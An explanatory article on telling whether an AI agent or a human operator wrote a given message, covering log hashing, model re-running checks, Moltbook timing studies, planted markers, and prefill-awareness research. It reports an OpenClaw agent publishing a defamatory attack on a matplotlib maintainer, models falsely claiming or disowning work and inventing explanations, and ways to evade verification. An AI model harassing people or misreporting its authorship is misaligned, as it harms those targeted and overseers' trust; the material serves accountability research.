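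A shop with human operators could use an enclave too. The program inside would accept operator-17's messages only with her signature, label them as hers, and sign the AI's messages with its own key. The operators could still take over, but not under the name "robin-ai".

### Checking by re-running the model

Another approach is to test whether the AI would plausibly have produced the words in the log. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A checker gives the same model the logged context, which is all the text the model had before it replied, and looks up the probability of each token in the logged reply. The model doesn't need to write the same reply again, so the randomness that made Deep Blue hard to replay doesn't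 rule out this test. The check is also quick, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing reply at once.

Suppose the log attributes a 40-token reply to Robin's AI. A token's surprise in bits, log₂(1/p), measures how unlikely it was, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. Surprise goes up by one bit each time p halves. The table uses invented numbers to compare a reply that the AI wrote with the same reply after an operator has changed three tokens to ones to which the model had assigned very low probabilities.

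| Probability of the token | Surprise per token | Tokens in the AI's reply | Tokens in the edited reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 30 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 8 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 2 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0 | 3 |
| **Total surprise** | | **19 bits** | **58 bits** |

The model had about one chance in 600,000 of writing exactly the first reply. Almost any particular reply of that length is improbable, so a low probability alone isn't suspicious, and the checker has to compare the total with the model's usual range. If 99% of the model's genuine 40-token replies score below 35 bits, the first reply passes easily and the edited one fails.

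A pass is stronger evidence that the AI wrote a reply when human writing rarely passes. Suppose 2% of the replies that operators type score below 35 bits and so pass, mostly because they contain stock phrases. A reply is then about 50 times as likely to pass if the AI wrote it as if an operator did. Suppose also that the AI wrote 800 out of 1,000 replies and operators typed the rest. Then 792 of the AI's replies and 4 of the operators' would pass, so a reply that passes has a 99.5% chance of being the AI's.

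When human intervention is rare, most failures can be false alarms. If operators type only 10 replies out of 10,000, about 100 of the AI's replies will fail by chance, while only about 10 failures will come from replies the operators typed.

The test also depends on an accurate context. If the shop leaves an operator's private note out of the log, the checker will score the reply without it. An offer of free delivery prompted by the note may then look very unlikely, so the test can reveal a hidden instruction even if no outside party ever received it. The checker also needs the model version that produced the reply. Most shops rent their model, so only the AI company can run the test, and it may have retired that version by the time of the dispute.

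### How reliable the tests are

Researchers developed most of these methods to catch a different kind of cheating, in which a company charges for a large model but secretly runs a cheaper one. The methods have to allow for small rounding differences between computers. Horace He (2025) asked a model the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off, as described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and still got 80 different answers because the server grouped requests differently each time. With software that always did the arithmetic in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

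TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, has the server save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it generates text. A checker repeats the calculations and compares them with the fingerprint. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so Robin's 40-token reply would need about half a kilobyte.

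The fingerprint alone can't rule out a hidden operator, because a model can process text that a human typed. A dishonest shop could run the operator's reply through the model after she wrote it and save a genuine fingerprint. The checker therefore also has to test whether the model would have chosen those tokens.

*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) checks a server's output using the random seed, the starting number that determines the software's random choices. With the same seed, an honest server and a checker should pick the same token almost every time. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a normal model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money, with an AUC above 0.999. Given one honest and one dishonest output, it would rate the dishonest one as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which compares internal calculations, needed only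 two tokens.

In related work on stolen models, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) used similar checks to limit how much information a compromised server could hide in its choice of words. On one 30-billion-parameter model, they cut this to under 0.5% of what the server could otherwise have sent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

These error rates are impressive, but none of the three studies tested replies that a human had typed or edited. Human writing should usually be easier to detect than output from a slightly compressed copy of the same model, because people choose words to which the model assigns low probability. A one-word edit may be harder to detect. Changing "can" to "can't" would reverse the shop's answer to the customer, but it could lower the reply's log-probability by only a few bits if the model had assigned both words substantial probability.

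### When the human pastes the model's words

An operator can also send text that the AI wrote. She takes over Robin, opens the same model in another window, gives it the conversation and pastes in its reply. Every token is one the model would plausibly generate, so the likelihood test passes the reply as often as it passes the AI's own messages. If half of the 200 operator replies in the earlier example were pasted this way, 893 replies would pass, and operators would have sent 101 of them, or 11%.

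The seed can help expose a pasted reply. If the other window used a different seed, a checker using Robin's seed would expect to match only about 31 of the 40 tokens in the reply above, compared with nearly all 40 for a genuine reply. But the shop must commit to the seed in advance. Otherwise it can try seeds until one produces the pasted reply, which would take about 600,000 attempts on average and is easy for a computer. The shop could use the previous entry's hash as the seed, provided an outside witness already has that hash.

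Even this doesn't stop an operator from choosing between drafts. Suppose the AI refuses to refund the split boots nine times out of ten. The operator can keep pressing "regenerate" until it agrees, then send that reply without changing a word. If each attempt has its own properly committed seed, the reply will pass every test, even though the operator decided that the customer would get his money. To make her part visible, the software has to log every draft, including the ones nobody sent.

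## Working out who acted when the records are missing

Hash chains, signatures and re-running the model all depend on something the company kept. A customer who suspects that a person took over Robin has only the messages and their timestamps. Researchers who study AI agents on public websites can likewise see what each account posted and when, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### A forum where anyone could post as any agent

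Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. People can read it, but only agents are meant to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a person set up an AI agent, describe its personality in a file called SOUL.md and leave it running. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread worldwide as examples of what AI does when people leave it alone.

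Li recounts that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 people ran the site's 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed back end to post as any agent. A post under an agent's name might therefore have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger.

Even with the database closed, a person could post through an agent's account. Moltbook sets a puzzle meant to keep people out, but 10a Labs (2026) reports in *When Agents Talk* that people can get past it by hand or with an AI model, and then post with an ordinary program. 10a Labs recorded one burst of about 5,000 posts in a minute. Cha and Kim (2026) studied the site in April and May for *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* and still couldn't verify that every account was non-human.

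### Reading the gaps between posts

Li tried to separate human from AI activity by timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, a cycle known as its heartbeat. Each time, the agent reads the site and decides whether to post. Without prompting from its owner, an agent should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner may tell it to post at any time.

The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the gaps are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Here are two invented agents that each post six times in 20 hours:

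| | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Second agent | 1, 1, 13, 1, 4 | 4 | 4.65 | 1.16 |

The second agent's gaps differ from the mean by −3, −3, 9, −3 and 0 hours. The squares of these differences average 21.6, the square root of that is 4.65, and dividing by 4 gives 1.16.

Li read a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had the five posts the method needs. Among those authors, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0, and 29.9% were in between.

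Li then traced six viral themes to the first author to post on each, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the method could classify only four of the first authors. Since 84.7% of all classified authors were not in the autonomous group, four picked at random would all fall outside that group about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

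Li attributes the anti-human manifestos to people, but not on the basis of the coefficient, since their first author had a middling 0.88. The evidence is that the manifestos became about seven times rarer after Moltbook shut down for a few days and reopened. But posts with the phrase "my human" also became about four times rarer, and Li traces that phrase to topics that Moltbook suggested to agents.

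### How an undisturbed agent can look human

An agent can post unevenly without human help because it doesn't post every time it wakes. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with the same probability, p, each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will be close to √(1 − p) over a long period. That is 0.71 if it posts half the time and 0.95 if it posts one time in ten. In the second case, chance alone could push the coefficient past 1.0 over a handful of posts. The long-run coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three times out of four.

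The heartbeat may not explain even the agents that looked regular. Li puts Moltbook's minimum interval at four hours, which lets an agent wake at most six times a day, yet the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, give OpenClaw's default interval as 30 minutes, which would fit that rate better. Some of these accounts could also be people's scripts running on a timer.

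Very mechanical timing can point to a person. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected in the site's first days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script. A program evidently sent the comments, but we can't tell from that whether a human or an AI chose their content.

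Timing is also a poor guide to who composed a post. An owner who types "post something now" makes the intervals between posts uneven, even though the AI writes every word. An owner can also put "promote my cryptocurrency" in the agent's personality file, and the agent will then promote it at regular intervals, though the idea was the owner's.

### The shutdown as a test of the method

Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the security breach and cancelled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one when the site came back. Li uses this as the main test of the method. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li's final count gives 54.8% for the overall figure, which would make the difference smaller. Li thinks people who had been steering their agents came back first.

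The result may show only that some owners were more attentive. Someone had to reconnect the autonomous agents too, and an owner who checked his agent every hour would have done so sooner than one who had forgotten about it, even if he had written none of its posts. Elsewhere, Li gives nearly the opposite account, saying the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% after the restart because heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did.

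A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, 11 times before a 44-hour silence and 11 times after it. It has 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of 1.44, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the shutdown gap. If that gap stayed in the data, agents that had posted before the shutdown and came back promptly would tend to look human-influenced whoever was running them, and the test would be partly circular. The silence may also have been longer than 44 hours, since Li's closing and reopening times are about 68 hours apart. A 68-hour gap would raise the same agent's coefficient to 1.93.

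Li also looked for human influence in the posts, by checking for promotional language and signs of a completed task, and in the owners' Twitter accounts, by checking whether they looked disposable. Neither kind of evidence was significantly associated with regular or irregular posting. Li argues that each measure captures a different kind of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can have adverts posted on a schedule, but we would expect the same result if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement. Li acknowledges that nobody had a set of posts whose true origin was known. A researcher could make one by running a hundred agents for two weeks and having people write the posts for half of them.

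### A second count of the same site

Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts to test whether agents resemble their owners. Any resemblance would be trivial if the owners were typing the posts themselves, so the researchers repeated their analysis without the agents that looked human-controlled. They used Li's threshold of 1.0, which flagged 2,142 agents, or 20.1% of the total.

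Most of the difference between that figure and Li's 54.8% comes from their different denominators. Only 4,197 of the agents had the three posts needed to calculate a coefficient, and 2,142 is 51% of those.

The researchers' other test flagged an agent if it met at least three of four conditions:

- fewer than 10% of its posts came between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time
- it was inactive for more than 12 hours at a stretch
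- its number of posts per hour varied more than for 90% of agents
- more than 90% of its posts came at a weekend.

This test flagged 942 agents, which is 8.8% of the sample or 22% of those with enough posts. Two reasonable timing tests therefore differ by more than a factor of two on the same agents, and neither gives a reliable count of human-controlled accounts. The second test can err in either direction. An owner in Tokyo who types all day will seem to be awake through the American night, while an agent that posts just three times, at random hours, has a 30% chance of never posting at night. Luo and colleagues only needed to show that their main result survived both exclusions, which it largely did.

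Timing is probably more useful for comparing an agent's replies with its own earlier ones. If Robin has answered within three seconds for months, and one afternoon every reply from 14:05 to 14:17 takes between 40 and 90 seconds, a customer has some reason to suspect that a human has taken over. A slow server would look similar, though it would probably slow down other customers' chats too.

### Speed and style

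A very fast reply is good evidence that nobody typed it by hand. At a typical speed of 40 words a minute, a 200-word answer takes about five minutes to type, so a person couldn't type one within four seconds of a question arriving. A person could still have pasted a stock reply or approved an AI's draft. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that a human wrote it, because software can easily wait before sending.

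Style might reveal where one author stops and another starts. In 2025, PAN, an annual competition in text forensics, asked entrants to find the sentences in a document where the author changes. Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues (2025) reported that their entry scored 0.92 on easy documents, where the topic also varied, and 0.72 on hard ones, where every sentence was about the same topic. A score of 1 would mean no missed changes and no false alarms. A takeover in a support chat is like the hard documents, because the AI and the operator are both writing about the same product. The contest also used only human authors, so it didn't test whether style can reveal a switch between a human and an AI.

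Another PAN contest that year was closer to the problem of a shared agent, because entrants had to sort texts into six kinds of human and AI authorship, such as human writing that an AI had polished and AI writing that a human had edited. The best entry, by Macko (2025), recognised about 64% of the texts in an average category. That is far better than guessing, but not good enough to settle a dispute about one message.

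Style is also an uncertain guide because an agent may write like its owner. Luo and colleagues measured 43 features of the posts and tweets, including topics, sentiment, capital letters and pronouns, and found that agents resembled their own owners on 37 of them. They think the most likely reason is that an agent picks up its owner's habits from his messages and files. The correlations were weak, at most about 0.17, but the resemblance remained after the researchers removed the suspicious accounts. So if an agent's post sounds like its owner, he may have typed it, or the agent may have worked for him long enough to pick up his style. A support AI that learns from thousands of old staff replies would presumably come to sound like the staff.

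### Planted markers

An outsider can also add evidence. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace a harmful agent to the person who runs it. Most capable agents send everything they read to a model on an AI company's servers, and the company logs each request under a customer account. An investigator puts a unique code, such as a made-up reference number, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The AI company then finds the account by searching its logs from around that time for the code.

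An owner who wants to avoid this can have software reword everything before it reaches the model. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues plant several ordinary traits that should survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and the way he frames the conversation. Each trait is common, so the owner's software can't easily spot the planted ones, but few conversations at any one time should have the same combination. In one test, they planted five traits in each marked conversation and counted a match when the detector found at least three. This found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. With 10,000 other conversations going on, that would be 150 false matches, so the method produces a list of suspects rather than a single conversation. It found only 19.2% of marked conversations when the owner's software knew all the possible traits and rewrote each one it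 saw.

A match identifies the account that paid for the model, but it doesn't show who decided what the agent did. The owner may have been asleep, or he may have typed "write something nasty about this man" a minute earlier. The AI company might be able to find out which, because the same log should contain any instruction he sent through the model. If no AI company finds the code in its logs, the owner may have read the message and answered it himself, or he may be running a model on his own computer, where no AI company would log it.

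### Giving the two possible authors different facts

A dispute over who was writing disabled people's messages led researchers to a much stronger test. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak, often an autistic person, while that person types. In the early 1990s, people whom doctors had considered severely disabled seemed to write fluently and thoughtfully with this method. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, so courts needed to know whose words they were. This was a case of blended control. The typist and the helper were moving the same hand, so no record of the keystrokes could have shown which of them chose the words.

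Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested whether the typist or the helper was choosing the words by controlling what each one knew. The study involved 12 autistic typists and nine helpers. The typist saw a picture of an everyday object and had to type its name. The helper sometimes saw the same picture, sometimes a different one and sometimes none. No typist correctly named a picture that the helper hadn't seen. When the two saw different pictures, the typed word sometimes named the helper's picture.

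Other researchers got the same result with other tasks, but Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) tested 43 students and reported that some could pass on words their helpers hadn't seen. Mostert (2001) reviewed the research and found that positive results came mainly from studies with weaker controls. Schlosser and colleagues (2014) later reviewed the evidence and concluded that the helpers were the authors.

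Most of the helpers were sincere, so asking them would not have exposed the problem. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow had volunteers rest their fingers on a partner's and try to sense the partner's answers to simple questions. The partner was working with the researchers and never heard the questions. The volunteers still answered most of the easy ones correctly, and they attributed those answers partly to the partner.

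The same design would work for a chat agent. With the shoe shop's permission, an auditor could create 40 test customers with invented orders. Each order lists one of eight warehouses, but the auditor controls what the AI's copy of the order shows and what the operator's screen shows. Each customer then asks where their parcel was sent from.

| Number of customers | AI's copy | Operator's screen | What the answer can show |
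|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Leeds | Derby | Whose information reached the customer |
| 10 | Leeds | Blank | Whether the AI's information gets through |
| 10 | Blank | Derby | Whether the operator's information gets through |
| 10 | Leeds | Leeds | Whether Robin can answer the question at all |

The warehouses should vary at random from one customer to the next, so that a guess is right only one time in eight. The operators shouldn't know which customers are tests, and whoever scores the answers shouldn't know what each side saw. Real customers should never take part, because some of them would get false information.

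If only the operator could see "Derby" and it appears in the reply, the information came from her. She may have typed the answer, edited a draft or sent the AI a private note. This is one of the few tests that can expose a hidden instruction without access to the AI's context. But a reply of "Leeds" doesn't prove that she was absent, because she may have approved the AI's draft without checking it. The test doesn't work if the operator can read the AI's copy of the order. The result covers only the moments when a test customer was asking, so the auditor should spread the questions over different shifts and stages of a chat.

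A customer acting alone can't change the shop's screens, but he can send a file that people and software read differently. He might attach a receipt with one order number in black and another in white on a white background, then ask Robin to confirm the number. If Robin quotes the white one, software almost certainly read the file. The customer learns very little if Robin quotes the black one, because an AI might also ignore hidden text.

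### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free, widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to it (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the proposal. The account, an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice. Nobody knew who ran the agent, or whether that person had told it to attack him.

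The best records no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the machine and server the agent ran on. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so a search for a planted marker would have needed help from all of them, and none would have had a complete record.

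Shambaugh had to work from public traces. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he shows that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. In a later post on the blog, he adds that the agent researched him and wrote posts of about 1,000 words too quickly for a human to have done it by hand.

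Bayes' rule can combine the two signals. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by how likely each signal would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities here are invented, and the three explanations start out equally likely.

| | The AI acted without instructions | The operator told the AI to attack | A human did it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
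| Starting probability | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of regular activity day and night | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Chance of such fast writing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The two chances multiplied | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| **Final probability** | **53.1%** | **46.5%** | **0.4%** |

Multiplying the two chances assumes that the signals are independent under each explanation, but they may not be. A human who used software to seem active all night would probably also use it to write. If fast writing were certain in that case, the last column's product would be 0.05, and its final probability would rise to 3.6%.

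The agent's regular activity and writing speed nearly rule out a human working by hand, but they barely help distinguish between the other explanations. The operator could have sent a single message, "write a post about him", without disturbing the agent's rhythm or slowing its writing. Shambaugh considers the regular activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it is good evidence only that software was doing the work, not that it did so without instructions.

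On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. That makes autonomy nearly four times as likely as direction by the operator, while the table makes it only slightly more likely, so most of his confidence has to come from other evidence. He points out that the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. On the other side, the operator was anonymous, could have sent messages at any time and waited six days to come forward. Shambaugh also counts Li's Moltbook figure, which he gives as 54%, as evidence that a human was pretending to be an AI. He admits that the figure may include people who merely prompted their agents. It deserves little weight, given the problems with the timing method.

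The operator, still anonymous, eventually published a statement describing a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software with very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and claimed that their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* notes that it is unclear why the operator then left the agent running for six days.

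The statement fits the first explanation, but an operator who had ordered the attack would probably have denied it too. If an innocent operator had a 90% chance of making this denial and a guilty one 70%, the odds in favour of autonomy would rise only from 8:7 to about 3:2. The wording doesn't help either. Between two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is literally an admission, though a "not" is almost certainly missing.

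The operator may also have influenced the attack long before it happened. The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator claimed not to know when that instruction had appeared. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes, as if written in a word processor, while the agent's posts had straight ones. In the copy of the file on The Shamblog, the passage that begins "Don't stand down" also has curly apostrophes, while the rest has straight ones. The operator may well have pasted that passage in, though the agent could also have copied it from a website. Any record of who changed the file was probably on the server that the operator deleted.

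## Asking the AI which outputs were its own

An investigator can usually question the AI even when the logs are gone, but a language model normally has no memory of writing anything. After an operator hands Robin back, the AI can read the whole chat, and if asked which messages it wrote, it may answer as though it remembers.

### What the AI reads after a handback

Each time the customer writes, the chat software sends the model the whole conversation again. The software labels each message with a role, usually "user" for the customer and "assistant" for Robin, and joins the messages into one string of tokens with a marker at the start of each turn. The model then continues the string.

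Suppose an operator takes over for 12 minutes and promises a refund. Her messages go out under the assistant's name, Robin, so the software will probably record them as the assistant's. When the AI returns, her promise appears after the same marker as the AI's own messages, and nothing in the text shows who wrote what unless someone adds a label. Researchers call text like hers a prefill, meaning text in the model's turn that the model didn't generate.

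The model's internal calculations depend only on the tokens, so the same sentence in the same chat produces practically the same calculations whether the model generated it or a person typed it. The calculations therefore contain no hidden signature of the author. The model can only detect that it would have been unlikely to write a message. A checker gets the same evidence by re-running the model, so both methods can misattribute a reply pasted from another copy of the model.

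### How often a model notices

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text into the model's turn and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier content. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

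| What the researchers inserted | Closest case in the shop | Share that Opus 4.5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the model's reasoning | A hidden instruction | 34% |
| The first 25 or so words of a reply | An operator starts a reply and the AI finishes it | 35% |
| A complete earlier message | A takeover | 9% |

These figures are for insertions that argued against the model's usual preference. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when nobody had inserted anything.

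In these trials, Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text itself, after the researchers asked it to argue for the other option. When a different model rephrased the text, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold. Text typed by a human operator would probably stand out too, but the researchers didn't test any. When the writer of the insertions was first shown five of the model's genuine answers to imitate, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds. Staff who have learned to sound like Robin might be just as hard to detect.

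Detection also depended on how the researchers asked the question. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. But in 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure, mainly a visible tag around the reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely writes this tag for casual questions, and an operator's ordinary message would not contain it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, catching 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the openings, with a false-alarm rate of up to 4%. Four of the eight models caught almost nothing. One of them, DeepSeek V3, accepted as its own nearly all of about 2,000 insertions written in pirate dialect.

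### Changing course without noticing

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the model returned to its usual preference after an insertion, and found that this had almost no correlation with whether it detected the insertion. After a false earlier message, Opus 4.5 returned to its own view without flagging the message in 28% of trials, and flagged the message but kept the inserted view in 4%.

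In one trial, an inserted message expressed a preference for a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden. The model then chose the wildflowers and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." The model had given no first answer, so it made up this explanation.

Robin could do the same after a handback. If the operator has promised a refund and the AI thinks the policy forbids it, the AI may apologise for "my earlier mistake" and withdraw the offer. Someone reading the chat would think one party had changed its mind when two parties had disagreed, so the apology isn't evidence that the AI made the promise.

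### What the scores mean

A model that answers "me" every time will never raise a false alarm, and one that answers "not me" every time will catch every insertion. Balanced accuracy gives neither any credit for this. It is the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted messages disowned + share of own messages claimed)

Suppose Robin sent 1,000 messages, of which operators typed 200. The third row uses Opus 4.5's results for complete earlier messages.

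| How the model answers | Operators' messages disowned | Own messages claimed | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "me" | 0% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Always "not me" | 100% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Like Opus 4.5 | 9% | 100% | 81.8% | 54.5% |

An accuracy of 81.8% is barely better than the 80% a model would get by always saying "me". *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found the same problem when it asked five commercial models whether they had written a given piece of code. Only a third of the samples were the model's own, so always answering "no" would have scored 66.7%. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% on every model and test set, barely better than chance. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models also did little better than guessing when asked which of ten models had written a text.

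Balanced accuracy still doesn't show that one answer can be much more informative to an investigator than the other. In the third row, the model outputs "not me" for 18 messages, all of which operators typed. It outputs "me" for the other 982, of which operators typed 182, or 18.5%. Operators typed 20% of all the messages, so a "me" barely changes the investigator's estimate of who typed a given message.

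A "not me" answer is much stronger evidence, but only if the model very rarely gives it for its own messages. If it did so for just 1% of its 800 messages, there would be 8 false alarms alongside the 18 correct answers, and "not me" would be right only 69% of the time.

Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy in recognizing whether complete earlier messages were its own also rose, from near chance to about 70%, when Wang and colleagues let it reason first or told it how insertions work and what signs to look for.

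### Claiming successes and disowning work

The same researchers also showed models long records of AI agents fixing software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say the work was their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a fix made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini could describe every step because it had been given the whole record, so its detailed account was no evidence that it had done the work.

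Claude Opus 4.6 did the opposite, labeling almost everything as not its own, including most of its successful fixes. A more detailed question raised its balanced accuracy on these records from 54% to 86%. But asking Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its score from 80% to 52%, even though reasoning had helped it with the preference questions. An investigator can't assume a wording that works for one model or task will work for another.

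Models also tend to claim writing that looks good as their own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text well when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but often did worse than chance against a stronger one, because they claimed the stronger model's text. They were also generally less accurate when the text appeared in their own turns than when a user showed it to them, which matters here because a handback puts the operator's words in the AI's own turns.

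Length alone may mislead a model about which code it wrote. When Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to pick their own solution from a pair, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek V3, which wrote shorter code, but only 32% against GPT-5. In the shop, the AI might say it wrote an operator's long, careful apology and deny writing her curt one.

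Hidden formatting is another source of error. The testing software that Wang and colleagues used attached coded tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. People couldn't see the tags in the normal viewer, but the models received them. Opus 4.5 correctly said it hadn't written one tagged message, but gave the tag as a reason. In ordinary chats, removing the tags changed the rate of its answers by 24 percentage points. Support software could easily add similar codes, for example if it stores staff messages in a different format. The AI might then identify every operator's message correctly until an update removed the codes.

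### Why an 88% detection rate proves little

Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the records showing serious misconduct, such as an AI agent accessing data without permission. Another model had written these records, and this is the most impressive figure in the study. But the researchers had no comparable records of Opus 4.5 misbehaving, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct.

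The AI disowned 88% of the misconduct that was not its own, but this figure doesn't show whether its denials are reliable. If it would always admit its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy would be 94%. If it would disown its own misconduct 88% of the time too, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its denials would not be evidence of who acted. Inquiries face this problem because they usually begin when something has gone wrong.

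The model doesn't always deny bad behaviour, either. In another test, the inserted answer was that waking a niece for school is immoral. Opus 4.5 reversed the answer but accepted the blame, saying, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." When the researchers asked about ethics and AI behaviour, the model rejected far more of the inserted positions but almost never said that someone else had written them.

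### What happens inside the model

The model's calculations may contain better evidence than its answers. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% favourite and a 1% alternative give 0.06. The researchers report that entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. When five models read answers to the same questions, each was most certain when reading its own. The effect was practically absent in the smallest models.

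However, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, used a different mechanism when asked whether someone had inserted text. The researchers told it to think of a food and started its answer for it with "Haggis is". It usually reported the insertion. They then replaced its stored calculations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. The answer stayed the same, but the model stopped reporting an insertion. Across five topics, the probability it gave to "prefilled" fell from 56–99% to less than 1% for four of them and to 16% for the other.

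The reverse swap made the model deny writing answers that it had freely written. Both swaps worked even when made just before the verdict, so the model was comparing the answer with the question at that point, not recalling an earlier judgement. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap related to entropy and surprise, the verdict didn't change. A model can therefore show signs of recognising its own text without using them in its verdict.

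In Anthropic's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude sometimes falsely said it had meant to produce a word. The researchers showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced a random word into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident. But when the researchers also planted the word's concept in the model's calculations from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

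This suggests that a model can check a word against what it was previously about to say, rather than only reread the chat. It also shows that the model's explanation can be false. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could often notice a planted concept without being able to identify it, and named some common, concrete thing instead. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detected planted concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms. A model may therefore correctly report that something is odd but misidentify it.

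An investigator with access to the model's internals could test authorship without asking the AI. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts authorship from a model's internal activations. Most organizations would need the AI company's help to do this, as they would to re-run the model.

### How much weight the answer deserves

An AI's claim that it produced an output should carry almost no weight as evidence. Its denial is a reason to look for other evidence, provided the same model rarely denies producing its own outputs in similar chats. Its explanation is useful only if it points to something people can check, such as a change in punctuation or a fact that wasn't in the AI's copy of the order.

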